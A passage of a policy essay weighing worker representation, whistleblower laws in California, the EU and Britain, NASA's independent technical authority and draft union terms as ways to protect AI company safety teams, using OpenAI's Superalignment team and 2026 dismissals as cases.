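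French law also requires members of the staff committee to alert the employer if they learn of a serious risk to public health or the environment. The employer must then examine the matter with the member who raised it and report what it will do. The rule was written with products and manufacturing processes in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The rule doesn't let the committee stop a release, but it makes danger to outsiders part of the representatives' job, which the German and British rules on workplace safety do not.

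### Decisions taken in California

All of these rights bind the local employer, but a foreign parent company may make the real decision. Under the EU's directive on collective redundancies, a subsidiary must consult its staff even if its parent decided on the cuts, and it cannot excuse a failure to consult by saying that the parent withheld information. Britain kept a similar rule after leaving the EU.

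The directive applies only once someone plans redundancies. An executive in California can cut a safety team's computing power, restrict its access to a model or overrule its findings without dismissing anyone in Europe. If a works council learned of such a decision, it would still be talking to local managers who had no power to change it.

Google's recent changes make this worse for its London staff. DeepMind is headquartered in London, but in August 2026 Google began concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the work on Gemini, had moved there, and DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had taken a more strategic role as chairman. Google said London remained an important hub.

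London's researchers still have influence if Google cannot easily replace them. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing people and has not made layoffs in years. Liguori argues that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance, so their owners could not withstand a strike. She may be right about a strike by the people who keep the models running, but a company that expected one in London could move more of that work to California, where staff have no recognised union.

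A company with at least 1,000 employees in the European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two countries, can be required to set up a European works council, even if it is based elsewhere. Management must inform and consult this council on matters that affect more than one of those countries. Google is large enough, but many AI developers employ too few people in Europe, and British staff no longer count towards the thresholds.

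National rights would give staff more influence at a company that makes its main decisions in Europe. The staff committee at Mistral, an AI developer based in Paris, would deal with the executives who decide when to release a model and how much computing power each team gets. It could question those executives about their decisions, but it would have no veto.

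## Would representation have changed the outcome, and do other protections work better?

OpenAI's safety staff had neither a union nor a works council when the company withheld promised computing power from its Superalignment team, dissolved that team in May 2024, and fired three researchers in October 2026. Nobody can know what elected representatives would have achieved in those disputes. The estimates below assume that staff had already elected representatives who backed the safety team and whose powers covered the subject in dispute, and that OpenAI obeyed any ruling.

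Two of those assumptions are optimistic. American employers can usually refuse to bargain over computing power, and representatives may not back a safety team when its loss would benefit their other members.

| Power | Computing power withheld | Team dissolved | Researchers dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Earlier proof of the shortfall, but probably no more processors | A short delay and a plan for the work | Reasons in advance, then probably the same result |
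| Consent | Probably more processors (guess) | Team might survive under a new head (guess) | Dismissals wait for an outsider's ruling |
| Just cause with arbitration | No effect | No effect | A ruling on the evidence, and perhaps a reinstatement (guess) |
| Stop-work | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Strike | Works only if the people training models join | Unlikely to happen | A union contract would probably forbid it |

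### The processors and the team

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of its secured computing power over four years, but the team lasted only about ten months. By then, OpenAI would have owed the team about 4% of the secured total if the allocation was spread evenly, or almost nothing if most of it was due in the fourth year.

Representatives with a right to information could have asked in July 2023 which schedule applied, and then requested the figures every quarter. The team would have known within months whether it was behind. But under a consultation right, OpenAI could have heard the complaint and continued as before.

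The team would probably have received more processors if worker representatives had had to consent to the allocation, because managers would have had to justify each cut to someone outside the company. But the representatives would have had to refuse consent while other members wanted the same processors. The same conflict between members would have made a strike difficult. OpenAI would probably have settled quickly if the people training its next model had walked out, but they had little reason to strike to reduce their own share of the computing power.

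Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had already resigned when OpenAI dissolved their team, and no power in the table could have kept them. Consultation might have produced a list of who would take over each project, which would have let staff check OpenAI's statement that the work was continuing. Representatives with a consent right could have insisted on a new head and a separate budget, but the remaining researchers might still have left. A strike looks very unlikely, since nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign six months earlier to bring Sam Altman back.

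### The three dismissals

Representation would have made the most difference in October 2026. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A consultation rule like Germany's would have forced the company to give its reasons to the representatives before dismissing him, but it could still have dismissed him a week later.

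Under a just-cause clause, an arbitrator could have made the final decision instead of the employer. American arbitrators usually ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly, whether it treated other people the same way, and whether the punishment fits the offence. On the public evidence, Wang had the strongest case, because OpenAI had given her the email access that she says it fired her over. Korbak's case would depend on the rules for talking to METR at the time, and Balesni's on whether he shared anything confidential.

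At least one of them would probably have won reinstatement or a lighter penalty. This is a low-confidence guess because OpenAI has not published its evidence. An arbitrator who saw proof that someone had leaked model designs would rightly uphold that dismissal. Reinstatement might also have achieved little, since the Leistritz case shows that someone can keep a job and a title for years without doing the work.

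A union with this clause would probably have given up the right to strike over dismissals, because American employers usually ask for a no-strike promise in exchange for arbitration. The right to stop work is irrelevant to all three disputes, but if it had covered danger to outsiders, it would have been far more useful to the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. They could have used it to halt the tests until the monitors worked.

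### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws protect individuals who report wrongdoing or danger, whether or not their colleagues support them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law to do this specifically for staff at leading AI companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law gives its widest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. The term leaves out contractors and outside evaluators. The law also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.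 In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

A covered employee may report two things:

- a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a breach of the law's own rules, which include a duty on large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk

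A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of the listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Other employees can report breaches of the law under California's general whistleblower rules, but not dangers that are legal.

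The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers quarterly.

SB 53 gives individual employees fairly strong remedies. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant a temporary order long before trial, and an appeal does not suspend it. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

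SB 53 would mostly not have covered the three disputes. If OpenAI made the 20% promise today and ignored it, an employee might be able to report the promise as a misleading statement, for which the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. The employee would be safer, but the team might still get no processors. Dissolving a team does not violate SB 53 unless the company promised in its framework to keep the team. The law also does not protect conversations with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. The three researchers would need to show that they had also warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and that OpenAI fired them partly for that warning.

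The two employees who warned executives about monitoring are a better fit, because they went to people with authority over them. They would still have needed reasonable cause to expect harm above the law's threshold. A ban on retaliation also doesn't oblige anyone to act on a warning, and OpenAI left its security as it was. LawAI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

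### European and British protection

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

An employee may report directly to a public authority. They may go to the press if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Once they show that they made a report and then lost their job, the employer must prove that it had other grounds for the dismissal. SB 53, by contrast, does not expressly protect public disclosure.

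The Directive protects people who report actual or reasonably suspected breaches of the law. That covers some safety concerns, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in Paris who believed that a company had skipped that assessment could report it. Dissolving a safety team or cutting its computing power would count as a breach only if the company could then no longer meet its duties. The Directive works through member states' employment law, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably get little protection.

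British whistleblowing law protects workers who report a danger to the health or safety of any individual, anywhere in the world, if they reasonably believe that the danger is real and that the report is in the public interest. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Compensation for a dismissed whistleblower has no upper limit. But Britain has no general AI regulator to receive these reports, so most would go to the employer.

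British law also has an unusual rule that might have helped Korbak. If an employer authorises a procedure for raising concerns with an outsider, the law treats a report made that way as a report to the employer. A British researcher could argue that an evaluation by METR was such a procedure. No court appears to have tested this argument for AI companies, and it would fail if the researcher had gone beyond what the employer allowed.

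A 2022 case shows a weakness in this protection. The head of financial audit at Gulf International Bank in London warned that one of its legal agreements was inadequate. The head of legal, who was responsible for the agreement, took the criticism personally and said she could not work with the auditor. The bank then dismissed the auditor. An employment tribunal found the dismissal unfair under ordinary rules, but the Court of Appeal accepted that the bank had acted because of how the auditor questioned a colleague's competence, not because of the warning itself. OpenAI drew much the same distinction when it said it fired its researchers for how they handled information.

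### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. A whistleblower who won could get reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration under agreements that staff signed in advance. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers the bill the strongest federal proposal. It notes that the "substantial and specific" standard already covers federal employees, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

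The bill has progressed slowly. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks it, lists no step after its referral to the Senate's labour committee, where only one of the 23 members had cosponsored it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That gave the proposal a better chance of a vote, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that wider efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled by the end of September.

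Companies made voluntary promises instead. On 29 September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) points out that the company fired the three researchers two days later. President Trump had called the accord "morally binding", which gives a dismissed researcher no grounds to sue. Grassley's bill might not have helped them either, because it protects reports to the government and inside the company, but not reports to outside organizations such as METR.

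### NASA's independent technical authority

Whistleblower laws leave managers in charge of the decision. A company could instead give its safety staff their own budget and the power to refuse. The best-known attempt at this came after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Unions represented many NASA engineers at the time but had no say in such a decision.

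That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle's safety staff depended for funding on the programme they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, decide alone whether to waive them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and the authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

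NASA set up a version under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved much of the authority to engineering managers at NASA's field centres. They still answered to the chief engineer on technical matters, rather than to the programme managers. Either side could take a disagreement up the chain, and the administrator made the final decision.

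Griffin used that power in June 2006. Before the shuttle Discovery's next flight, the chief engineer and the head of safety both declared it "no-go" because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway, and the two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but this doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because a flight with a small risk of disaster will usually return safely.

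Management still overrode an objection under the new system, but it did so openly. During Columbia's flight, the engineers' concerns barely reached senior managers. In 2006 two officials put their objection on record and kept their jobs, and the administrator was publicly responsible for overruling them. An AI company with the same rule could still release a model against its safety team's advice, but the chief executive would have to sign the decision.

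The best protection for Superalignment's computing power would have been a safety office with its own processors. Only the board would have been able to dissolve the office, and the executives in charge of product launches could not have dismissed its staff on their own. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, has only part of this authority. But such an office depends on the continued commitment of the organization's leaders. In July 2025, hundreds of current and former NASA employees signed a public declaration that objected, among other things, to weakening the agency's technical authority for reasons other than safety.

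### What representatives would add

Whistleblower laws depend on one person being willing to take a risk. LawAI warns that a company can often identify an anonymous reporter because few people know the facts, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to do so. A representative could present the same warning on behalf of ten colleagues. Representatives may also have paid time to collect evidence, as safety representatives do in Britain, while a whistleblower usually works alone and may have to pay a lawyer. Whistleblower laws also do not require a company to tell anyone that it plans to cut a safety team, whereas a works council could learn of the plan while there was still time to change it.

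An independent safety office would need help resisting less visible pressure, such as the bad performance reviews that SPEEA contested for Boeing's certification engineers. Representatives could also have a say in who leads the office, so that management could not appoint someone compliant on its own.

Unions have already supported legal protection for AI staff. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, labour groups backed SB 53 alongside AI safety organisations and Anthropic.

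Representatives lack the technical authority to decide whether a model is safe. People elected by 3,000 employees may know nothing about biological weapons, and being elected would not give them that expertise. They also owe their duty to the employees, whereas the head of a safety office could have a written duty to the public. The safety office should therefore decide whether a model is safe, while representatives protect the office's staff and watch for cuts.

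### Draft terms

A union could win protection from dismissal through ordinary bargaining. An American company could refuse to discuss most of the other terms below, so those terms would require the company's agreement or a new law. The numbers below are only illustrations.

1. **Computing power.** Each quarter, the safety team receives at least 5% of the computing hours the company uses for research. Within 14 days of the quarter's end, the company tells the representatives how many hours the team requested, received and used. It adds any shortfall to the next quarter. The main objection is that the company could reach 5% by relabelling product work as safety research, and an arbitrator would struggle to tell the difference.

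2. **Reorganisation.** The company gives the representatives and the board's safety committee 60 days' notice before it dissolves the team, moves more than a fifth of its members or reduces its access to models. The notice names who will take over each test. Critics would reply that AI companies change direction faster than this, and that the best researchers may leave during the 60 days anyway.

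3. **Dismissal and outside contact.** The company dismisses safety staff only for just cause, after giving them written allegations and a hearing before an independent arbitrator. A written protocol lists the approved evaluators and what staff may tell them, and contact within the protocol is never misconduct. This is hardest to defend when the company suspects espionage and needs to act the same day. It could suspend a researcher's access on full pay until the hearing, but a company acting in bad faith could use the suspension to remove someone just before a release.

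4. **A power to pause.** The head of the safety office may stop a test or delay a release for 72 hours if required monitoring is not working. Only the board's safety committee can lift the pause early. A rival might gain from the delay, but a more serious problem is that the head of safety may be afraid to use the power. Someone whose pay depends on the company's share price, and who expects the committee to side with the chief executive, may never pause anything.

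5. **Written overrides.** An executive who rejects a safety finding signs a statement of the reasons within 24 hours. Copies go to the board's safety committee, the representatives and any regulator with authority over the model. Lawyers would probably draft these statements with a future lawsuit in mind, and managers might press researchers not to write down their findings in the first place.

6. **Reports outside the company.** By law, employees, contractors and evaluators may report a substantial and specific danger to a named public authority, and a union representative may submit the report for them. The authority must reply within 30 days. This would let more people pass on secrets that could help criminals or foreign governments if they leaked. The authority would need secure systems and staff who understand the models, and it would have to hire them from the same small group of specialists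 that the companies are competing for.
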